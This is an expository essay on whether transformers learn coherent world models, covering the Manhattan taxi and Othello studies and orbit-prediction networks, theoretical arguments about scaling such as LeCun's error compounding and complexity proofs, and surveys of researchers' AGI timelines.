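In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe the language model that gave good directions around Manhattan without a coherent map. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them as lists of compass directions. They trained one transformer on the shortest routes and another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, which imitated traffic. A third learned from random walks through the streets.

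All three did very well on the usual tests. Almost every next turn they predicted was legal. For pairs of places it had not seen together, the transformer trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route 97% of the time. A linear probe could also read its current intersection 91% of the time. Vafa's team argued that a model can pass these tests without a sound map, and proposed two stricter measures.

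For example, suppose a driver starts in the south-west corner of a square grid with four intersections on each side. "North, east" and "east, north" lead to the same intersection, so the same routes can follow both. If a model allows "north, north" after one but not the other, it is treating one intersection as two. The compression score is the share of pairs of routes to the same intersection that the model treats alike.

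The routes "north" and "north, north" end at different intersections on the western edge. From either one, the driver can next go north, south or east, so checking only the next turn doesn't distinguish them. But a driver who has gone north once can do so twice more, while a driver who has gone north twice can do so only once more without leaving the grid. The distinction measure tests for such differences, however many turns it takes to reveal them. Its recall score is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and its precision score is the share of the model's differences that are real.

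In the actual test, a place also included the driver's destination, and a turn counted as allowed if the model gave it a probability of more than 1%. The detour test sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, and the model had to find its way from there.

| Training routes | Intersection readable | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each turn |
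|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 92% | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

For the transformer trained on shortest routes, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. Those routes average nearly 40 turns, so only about a third would include a detour. A single detour must therefore usually have made the route invalid.

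The team also drew the street map that the random-walk model's routes implied. The drawing program followed the real map wherever it could, but it had to add streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over others like flyovers. When the team put random mistakes into correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

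Distinction recall is a partly unfair test of a network trained only on shortest routes. Such training does little to make the network assign any probability to inefficient turns, and leaving them out would lower its score. But this doesn't explain its poor compression score, because the best way onwards from an intersection is the same however the driver got there. The probe could identify the intersection, but the network's behaviour still depended on the route taken to reach it.

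The random-walk model handled detours almost perfectly, although its implied map was incoherent. Even when the team replaced three-quarters of its turns at random, 74% of its routes were valid. This complicates the usual summary of the study, that a bad map leads to collapse. An internal map can evidently contain many errors and still be good enough for most journeys.

Vafa's team found a similar pattern in the two versions of Othello-GPT that Li's team had trained. The version trained on random games did well on both measures and kept playing legally when the team forced unexpected moves. The version trained on championship games did poorly on both measures and failed as soon as the team forced an unexpected move. Expert games cover only a small part of the possible games, just as shortest routes cover only a small part of the possible journeys. The random-game version also had far more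 training data, so variety may not be the only cause of the difference.

The measures need only a model's outputs, so they also apply to ordinary language models. The team gave eight models puzzles about how three people were seated, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it accepted the same further clues only 21% of the time. The other models did so between 8% and 53% of the time. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model, so the results don't show how coherent current models are.

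### Orbits without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet:

F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The same law also covers falling objects and tides, which Kepler's ellipses do not. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits would get as far as Newton.

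A transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 would be perfect.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa's team gave it a little training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and looked at how it generalised. Someone who knows Newton's law needs few examples to work out this force. The team trained the network on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly.

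The team then trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They ran the search separately on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When they gave a simpler method the planets' true masses and positions, the same search found Newton's law every time. The five formulas show that the network's force predictions followed no single law. They don't show that the network was calculating cosines, because the program returns its best guess even when no simple law fits.

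In a related test, the team trained networks on small sets of Othello games with arbitrary labels, giving the same label to any two games that led to the same board, and checked whether the networks labelled other games consistently. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating games with the same board alike, and one with no such training scored 0.71. When the team trained a network to output the board, it often got some squares wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one.

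This is compatible with Li's interventions, which showed that the network uses its internal model of the board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that it makes little use of that model when learning something else. A person who can picture an Othello board could easily say who has more discs, so the network's model is real but narrower than a person's.

### Why the orbit network failed

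Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more alike than tokens for opposite ends of the solar system, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Because the network represented distance so poorly, it could hardly find a law that depends on distance.

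Liu's team replaced the tokens with ordinary coordinates. It also added small random errors to the training data, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. Predictions improved, but the network still didn't settle on Newton's approach. It did so only when the team limited how far back it could look. Newton's law implies that, for a short time step Δ,

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ²a

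where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Two past positions are therefore enough if the network can work out the acceleration. With 100 past positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it.

The probes found this difference. With two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999) but the shape of the ellipse less well (about 0.9). The reverse was true with 100 positions, where R² was about 0.998 for the ellipse, again almost perfect, and about 0.9 for the force.

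The network that fitted ellipses also made better predictions, because small errors matter less when there are many points to fit. Training a network to predict accurately can therefore lead it away from the more general law. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument that a network must learn a world model to predict well. Several models can predict the same data, and the most useful one for new problems may not be the most accurate on the old ones.

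Liu's result has limits too. The team probed the network but did not intervene on it, so they did not show that the network used the force. The sun's pull was also the same in every simulation, while Vafa's team varied the masses. The researchers limited the network to two positions because they already knew Newton's law, but someone looking for an undiscovered law would not know which limit to choose.

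### Size, training objectives and pictures

Making a network larger did little for its sense of distance. In a simpler experiment with points moving back and forth along a line, Liu and colleagues varied the number of intervals V and the number of training tokens D, and found that the error in the network's internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. With 7,000 intervals, lengthening the list of numbers for each token from 32 to 768 made almost no difference, but reducing the number of intervals to 128 greatly improved the map. Adding data also improved the map, with diminishing returns.

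The evidence from language models is less clear. On the seating puzzles, Qwen 1.5's compression score rose from 21% with 72 billion parameters to 53% with 110 billion. Llama-3's rose from 18% with 8 billion to 25% with 70 billion, a difference that could be due to chance.

Another idea is to train networks to predict several turns at once, as in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026). A transformer that predicts only the next turn can ignore where a route is heading. Predicting several turns should make the network's activity more similar for different routes that have the same future.

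It can also make the network confuse those routes. In a small example, Zhong's team trained a network on two paths, A to C to E and B to D to E. Because C and D both lead to E, training the network to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the step from A to D, which never appeared in the data. On a street map, this would be a shortcut through a building. To discourage such shortcuts, the team added a penalty whenever the network's predicted future activity differed from its actual activity after following the true route. This method resembles LeCun's JEPA.

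On the Manhattan routes, the best version predicted eight turns ahead and used this penalty. Its activity became much more similar for routes that had reached the same place with the same destination (0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical, up from 0.69), but its behaviour changed far less. The compression score rose from 10.8% to 14.3%, and the share of valid routes with a 1% chance of detours rose from 69.2% to 73.3%. Both gains are barely large enough to rule out chance. Distinction precision fell from 35.7% to 28.5%, meaning that more of the differences the network drew between places were false. Multi-token prediction may help a little, but it did not produce a coherent map.

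Reinforcement learning also encourages a network to keep track of a state, because each action affects what it can do next. In *Thinking by Doing*, Shu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters on mazes and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes and a bad push can be impossible to undo. At first the model could act, see the result and act again up to 30 times. The team then gradually lowered this limit, so the model had to predict more of the results itself. It eventually solved 88% of mazes and 79% of Sokoban puzzles in one attempt without feedback. It may have learned to simulate the moves internally, but its success alone doesn't prove this.

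The earlier experiment with red and blue point clouds showed that networks that take images can still contain information they don't use. It tested only such networks, so it can't show whether learning from images makes a network's model of the world more coherent than learning from text alone.

### From small networks to frontier models

"Transformer" compares the Othello and taxi studies and calls the evidence mixed. The results are easier to reconcile if world models can vary in accuracy and in the tasks they are used for. Othello-GPT represents the board accurately, but it uses that representation for legal moves and hardly at all for other tasks. The random-walk network has a poor map but can still use it to get through detours. The orbit network predicts positions almost perfectly without a consistent law of force. Asking whether each network "has a world model" hides these differences,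 so it is more useful to ask what it represents, how accurately, and for which tasks it uses the representation.

The Othello result shows that training a transformer to predict the next token can produce an internal model of what the tokens describe. Frontier models are also largely transformers trained this way, so they could form such models too. But the result doesn't show that a frontier model has a good internal model of kitchens or traffic. Othello-GPT learned from about a billion moves on a board with 64 squares, and no collection of text or video covers the everyday world nearly as thoroughly.

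The failures carry over to frontier models even less directly. The taxi and orbit networks were trained only on directions or positions, whereas a frontier model has been trained on physics textbooks and can write a program to search a street map, so it could score far higher on detours. But accurate predictions and facts that can be read out of a network are still weak evidence that it has a coherent model of the world, because the reasons for this don't depend on the network's size.

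Researchers can apply Vafa's measures to a frontier model without access to its internal activity, by describing the same situation in two ways and checking whether the model's later answers agree. Probes and interventions need that access, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Independent researchers therefore have to use these methods mostly on open models, and the companies are best placed to find out whether their newest models use the information they represent internally.

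In the small networks, more varied routes and a better way of encoding positions made a much bigger difference than widening the network. If the same holds for frontier models, their world models will improve mainly through changes in data and training, which favours broad scaling over narrow scaling.

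## Theoretical arguments for and against

Tests of existing models can't prove that future ones will fail, so a sceptic who wants to show that scaling won't work needs an argument about the method itself. Some argue that language models inevitably drift into error, and others that human behaviour is too complex to learn from examples. Others argue that a transformer can't compute enough at once, or that it needs far too much data. A theorem from Google DeepMind supports one of the sceptics' premises and weakens another.

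### Errors that accumulate token by token

LeCun's best-known argument concerns the way language models write. They are autoregressive, which means that they produce one token at a time and base each token on the text so far. LeCun pictures the correct answers to a question as the branches of a tree, and assumes that:

1. each token has some probability e of leaving the tree;
2. this probability is the same for every token, whatever came before;
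3. an answer that has left the tree never gets back.

The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a probability e = 0.001 of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. In posts that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, LeCun accepts that training can reduce e but says it cannot eliminate the problem. He thinks solving it would require giving up autoregression while keeping the models' fluency. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he presented JEPA as the better path. Brown University (2026) reported after a talk there that he still sees language models as essentially a dead end.

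The algebra is right, so critics go after the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests comparing LeCun's formula with one that allows recovery. Let r be the chance, at each token, that an answer that has gone wrong gets back on track. The probability of being on track after n tokens is then

P = r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

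With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, this levels off at about 91%, however long the answer gets. The corrected mistakes stay in the text, which would matter in a contract but hardly matters in a chain of reasoning that ends in the right number.

A checking program helps even more. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. Without checking, it completes the proof 37% of the time. If a proof checker such as Lean rejects every wrong step, and the model can retry each one once with the same chance of success, it completes the proof 99% of the time.

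In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun called the second assumption, the independence of errors, a strong one (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*). Fridman asked whether a model might instead correct itself because its training data pull it back towards the truth.

Miranda proposes an experiment to decide between the two formulas but reports no results. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 allow a rough check. If errors occurred at a constant rate and were permanent, and longer tasks needed proportionally more tokens, the model's 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR measured only 27 minutes, so the model's success rate fell more slowly with task length than LeCun's formula predicts. This doesn't prove that the model recovers from mistakes, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty,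 and mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect.

LeCun's formula describes long, exact calculations done without tools well. In the Tower of Hanoi experiments, models' accuracy collapsed much as it would if errors accumulated. But even for this kind of work, the formula sets no fixed limit on length. The length at which a model succeeds half the time is about 0.69/e steps, where e is the chance of an error at each step, so halving e doubles that length. Time horizons that double every 131 days are compatible with the formula if e halves over the same period.

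It is also unclear why LeCun's argument should favour world models. Alaswad and colleagues repeat it and add that a world model can correct itself by comparing its predicted state with what it observes. But a coding agent also gets feedback from its environment when it runs its program and reads the error messages. A world model's errors accumulate too when it plans far ahead without new observations.

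### A proof that learning to be humanlike is infeasible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, make a much stronger claim. They say they have proved that nobody can feasibly build humanlike or human-level AI by learning from data.

Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the things people might do in them. The data contain no errors, she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, and a suitable program definitely exists. She has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

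Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here, s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. If there are eight possible behaviours and people might show two, a random choice is humanlike 25% of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that rate by a margin ε(n), which can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She also doesn't have to produce such a program every time she tries.

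van Rooij's team proves that no method can do this for every D in polynomial time, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The proof goes by contradiction:

- It starts from another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and the solver has to decide which.
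- The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
- Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the strings as if they were situations and the labels were behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat chance, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second.
- Ingenia's method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so no such method exists.

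Like most results of this kind, the proof relies on widely believed but unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks humanlike only until someone tests it rigorously.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that van Rooij's team uses the distribution D in two senses. D is human behaviour in their description of Ingenia's task, but in their proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The proof therefore shows that no method can quickly learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of those that are hard to learn.

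Guerzhoy illustrates the mistake by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in the ImageNet collection. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no network can feasibly learn to classify ImageNet, which networks have done since 2012. It would even rule out learning whether a picture is darker or lighter than medium grey.

Real data are learnable because they have structure. For example, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges that form shapes, which in turn form objects. Convolutional networks did well on ImageNet partly because their design suits the structure of photographs. Some other design may suit the structure of human behaviour, and van Rooij's proof doesn't rule out that possibility.

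van Rooij and colleagues do have material for an answer. They argue that human thinking is completely general, since a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any algorithm. If so, human behaviour might include the hard distributions after all. Guerzhoy considers this reply and finds two problems with it. People may only carry out algorithms that are familiar or close to familiar ones. And if they use pen and paper, the training data could include what they write, which might make learning much easier. Someone could hide the written steps, but then the task becomes artificial, like predicting an encrypted message without the key.

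Guerzhoy also discusses the restriction to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, which he thinks van Rooij considers somewhat important. The restriction still allows distributions that nobody has shown to occur in human behaviour, such as the outputs of cryptographic functions designed to be unpredictable. Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of human behaviour, which nobody has. Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof in its present form, but he does not claim to have shown that human-level AI is feasible.

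Even if the proof were repaired, most sceptics would find it awkward to rely on. It would apply to every method of learning from human behaviour, so it would count against a JEPA trained for that purpose as much as against a chatbot. It also concerns whether a system behaves like people, which is different from whether it performs as well as they do. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games, and people did not think its play was worse because it differed from a person's.

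### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The third argument is also mathematical, but its conclusion is narrower and much more secure. A transformer sends every token through a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3) and processes the tokens in parallel within each layer. A calculation whose later steps depend on earlier ones has to fit into those layers, unless the network learns a shortcut.

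The computer scientists William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve, in a single pass, only problems that a circuit of fixed depth could solve. Most computer scientists believe that such a circuit cannot work out where each of five cups ends up after an arbitrarily long sequence of shuffles, though nobody has proved this. If they are right, then for any such transformer there is a sequence of shuffles too long for it to follow in one pass.

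The limit rises when the model can write down intermediate results. It can note the order of the cups after the first shuffle, then read its note, apply the second shuffle and write down the new order, which makes each step easy. Because every token the model writes can depend on all the earlier ones, a 96-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can perform up to 96,000 layers of calculation in sequence.

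Merrill and Sabharwal later worked out how much written intermediate steps add to what a transformer can compute. A few steps add little, but if the number of steps can grow as a fixed power of the input's length, an idealised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit on a single pass therefore doesn't prove that a reasoning model will never solve a given problem of this kind.

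Even for single passes, the theorem covers inputs of unlimited length, so it implies little about inputs of any particular length. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Ten rounds, well within the depth of a large model, would be enough for 1,024 shuffles. However, training might not lead a network to find this method.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that critics who seem to say a network could not contain some ability often mean that it would not learn the ability from a feasible amount of data. He puts LeCun's argument about world models in this group, because a large enough neural network can in principle represent a world model.

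The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" is different, on his reading. It likens them to n-gram models, older programs that predict a word from a fixed number of preceding words. Those programs can't do some tasks, such as adding two numbers of arbitrary length. A transformer that writes out its working does not have that limit.

In practice, too, models carry out far longer procedures when they can write out their reasoning. A model that answers in one pass may not have enough depth for them. But each additional token is another chance to make a mistake, so a model that writes 50,000 tokens has to keep its error rate very low or correct itself along the way. Handing the calculation to a computer avoids both problems, if someone can express the task as a program.

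### How much data people need

People seem to learn language from a tiny fraction of the words that models need. A child encounters fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Chinchilla's training text had 1.4 trillion tokens, or roughly a trillion words, ten thousand times as much. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, over a hundred thousand times as much.

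*Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* adds that most neural networks need thousands of exposures to learn how an input relates to an output. People can often learn this from a few examples, some trial and error, or an explanation.

LeCun argues that children receive more data than language models do if visual input is counted. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun once estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, roughly fifty times the size of the text used to train a large language model at the time. On this view, text is a poor source of knowledge about the physical world, and LeCun proposes training on video and other sensory data.

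But raw bytes are a poor measure of what a child learns from, because most of what the eye receives in one second repeats the second before. Children blind from birth receive none of this visual data and still learn to speak and reason. The estimate weakens the claim that people learn everything from very little data, but it doesn't establish that video is what today's models are missing.

Sutskever thinks the problem lies in how models learn. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive after roughly ten hours of practice. He also described two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. The other practises for 100 hours, does nearly as well, and goes on to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student, and that more practice of the same kind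 will not make them like the second.

The usual reply is that people don't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be fairer to compare a model's pretraining with evolution and childhood together. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which our ancestors needed, but argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. People still learn them quickly and reliably, which suggests to him that the brain has a better general method of learning.

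The size of the human genome gives him some support. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each worth two bits, so it contains at most about 750 megabytes. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Evolution therefore can't have stored anything like a pretrained network in our genes. It could have stored a good learning rule and a general plan for the brain, since even a short program can specify a powerful learning method. If so, researchers might find a comparable method, quite possibly within deep learning.

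One argument for scaling compares the training of language models with natural selection. The Decoder reports that Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, draws this comparison. Maximising offspring is a simple rule, yet at a large enough scale it produced great complexity, and he thinks that reducing prediction error can do the same. He cites as evidence that models solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. The analogy shows that a simple objective can produce a complex result, but it doesn't show which one will follow, since only one of the millions of species that evolution produced does mathematics.

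A model that learns inefficiently could still reach human-level performance. A company pays for training once and can then run millions of copies of the model, so it can afford to train on ten thousand times as much text as a child hears, if that much text exists. The objection that models learn inefficiently is strongest where data are scarce, as in robotics, a new field of research or the private routines of a particular firm.

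### Learning after training

A person can learn a firm's private routines on the job, but most chatbots can't, because their weights are fixed. Further training can change the weights, but the network may then lose earlier skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* treats this as a basic difference from people, who can learn a second task without losing the first.

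This claim is too strong in practice. Engineers can reduce forgetting by mixing older material into the new training data. Further training also doesn't automatically damage related skills. The spatial training by Lee's team slightly raised a small model's scores on five other spatial tests closely related to the new material, though these results don't show what happened to unrelated skills.

Developers can also let a model learn without changing its weights. The model can pick up a new rule from a few examples in its prompt, save notes for later or look things up. The best evidence that this can work well is Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features. A model with fixed weights can learn as fast as people do, at least on such short games.

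Learning over months is harder. Notes work well for facts, such as which colleague approves invoices, but less well for skills that people can't easily put into words, such as judging when a client is losing patience. As notes build up, the model also has to find the right one when it's needed. In Epoch AI's board-game test, models struggled to improve with repeated play. These results are early, and a better memory system might change them quickly, as one did on ARC-AGI-3. For now, learning from long experience seems to be a weakness, but nobody has shown that present methods can't fix it.

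### Why capable agents must contain a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. This result counts against Brooks's older view that the world is its own best model.

The theorem makes these assumptions about the environment:

- It has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in.
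- The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other.
- The probabilities that govern what happens next never change.

A goal is a list of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest list. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent succeeds 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

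Let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and let P̂ be an estimate of it that someone works out from the agent's choices alone. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1, a suitable estimate satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points when n is 11, 7.5 points when n is 101 and 2.4 points when n is 1,001. An agent that can achieve longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model of its environment. This holds even for an agent that often fails, since the error at n = 1,001 is still at most about 7 points when δ = 0.9.

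The proof derives the estimate from the agent's choices. For example, suppose an agent will pull a lever 100 times, and each pull opens a door with some unknown probability. The agent must first commit to one of two goals, that the door opens at least 60 times or fewer than 60 times. A competent agent picks the more likely one. An observer can repeat the offer with other numbers to find where the agent switches goals. If it switches at about 70, it is acting as though the door opens 70% of the time. The observer needs only the agent's choices, so in principle the method works on a model whose weights are secret.

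Agents that optimize only for the next moment are an exception. Richens's team proves that even a perfect agent of this kind need not have learned any of the probabilities, because it only has to pick the best action. For the same reason, a system could do very well on single-step questions without a world model.

The team also tested the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. It trained agents on records of random actions, with longer records for some agents than others. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about performance. But the estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the agents managed deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. An agent with gaps in its abilities can therefore contain a good model, at least in an environment this simple.

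Agents can rarely observe everything in a real environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state or behave partly at random. It also shows that less general agents already contain enough information to reconstruct their environment.

### What the theorem does to the sceptics' case

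The theorem supports the sceptics' second premise, that human-level performance requires a robust world model. People can pursue a huge variety of multi-step goals, so an agent that matched them across all these goals would have to contain an accurate model of the environment. A system of disconnected rules of thumb could match people only on a narrower range of goals.

But the same reasoning makes it harder to defend the first premise, that current systems lack a world model. If a language model achieves a wide variety of goals that take many steps, a sceptic who accepts the theorem can't dismiss this as pattern matching without a world model. Every improvement on long tasks is then evidence that the language model has learned how its environment works.

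The strength of this evidence depends on the tasks. METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, and hours of human work are not the same as the number of sub-goals. The theorem also requires competence on a systematic set of goals, which no benchmark has tested. At most, long horizons suggest that the best models have learned how files, programs and error messages behave. They are not evidence about whether the models have learned how physical objects such as tables and falling boxes behave, and the models' poor results on physical prediction give no reason to think they have learned this well.

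Poor results don't prove the first premise either. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may have learned an accurate world model and still fail because it plans badly. The theorem shows only that success requires a world model, so failure doesn't imply that the agent lacks one.

It also uses a weak sense of "containing" a world model. The information must be recoverable from the agent's choices, but the agent need not consult it or simulate anything. A look-up table with the right action for every situation and goal would qualify. Further evidence is needed to show that an agent has a world model in the stronger sense of a compact representation that the network actually uses, as in the interventions on Othello-GPT.

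The error bound is also weak for rare events. When an event's probability P is 1%, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the permitted error is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than P. A generally competent agent can therefore be badly wrong about rare events, which fits the uneven abilities of current models.

The theorem also assumes that the rules of the environment stay the same. Closing streets in Manhattan changes the environment, so a navigator could satisfy the theorem and still fail when streets are closed. In 2024, Richens and his colleague Tom Everitt proved separately that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model, which represents what causes what. Adapting to these changes requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment, and it is closer to the robustness that sceptics ask for.

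Richens and colleagues argue that if a general agent must contain an accurate model of the world, training one is at least as hard as learning that model, which is hard because much of the real world is open-ended and unpredictable. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, go further and call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems that no computer model can capture. They add that such systems are non-ergodic, which roughly means that their past behaviour is not a reliable sample of what they may do in future.

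Human-level performance does not require a complete model of a system such as a conversation or a city. People cannot predict either in detail, but they hold conversations and get around cities using rough models that they correct as they go. Richens and colleagues also expect that an agent in an unpredictable environment will have to do some of its learning there. Current models' difficulty with learning from long experience is therefore a more serious problem for them than any of the impossibility proofs.

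## What researchers and forecasters expect

The most quoted figure from surveys of researchers comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which found that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. At about the same time, the research group AI Impacts found that researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. These results are compatible because AAAI asked how AGI will come about and AI Impacts asked when.

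### The 76% figure

In a survey by AAAI (2025), 76% of respondents considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, as quoted in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. AAAI published the survey in March 2025, in a report that 24 experienced researchers had worked on since the summer of 2024.

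Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* describes the AAAI survey result as being about large language models. AAAI's wording is broader, since current approaches also include video generators and game-playing agents. But it doesn't specify whether "scaling up" includes new training stages and tools, so some respondents may have rejected only scaling without these additions, and others the whole direction of the field.

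The 76% probably comes from fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI. If half of the 475 answered the question about AGI, the margin of error would be about five points, too small to cast doubt on the majority. A more serious problem is that people with strong views may have been more likely to answer.

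Of the respondents, 62% thought human-level reasoning would need a mix of techniques that is at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* presents this as a call for heavy use of an older kind of AI. It's unclear what "half" would mean in practice, though, since a language model that runs code is already partly symbolic.

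The survey is also old for this field. OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared while AAAI's panel was still working, and the near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier and the results on ARC-AGI-3 came later. Live Science supported the "dead end" reading by citing flat benchmark scores and the fact that GPT-5 had not been released. OpenAI released it a few months later, and scores kept rising. The survey is good evidence of what many academic researchers thought in 2024 and early 2025, but respondents might answer differently now.

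### Dates and what they refer to

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events in many fields. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts. Each of them asks about something different:

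| Source | Date of answers | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, assuming they do so before 2100 | 2050 |
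| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, does well on set exam and programming questions, and can assemble a model car | October 2032 |

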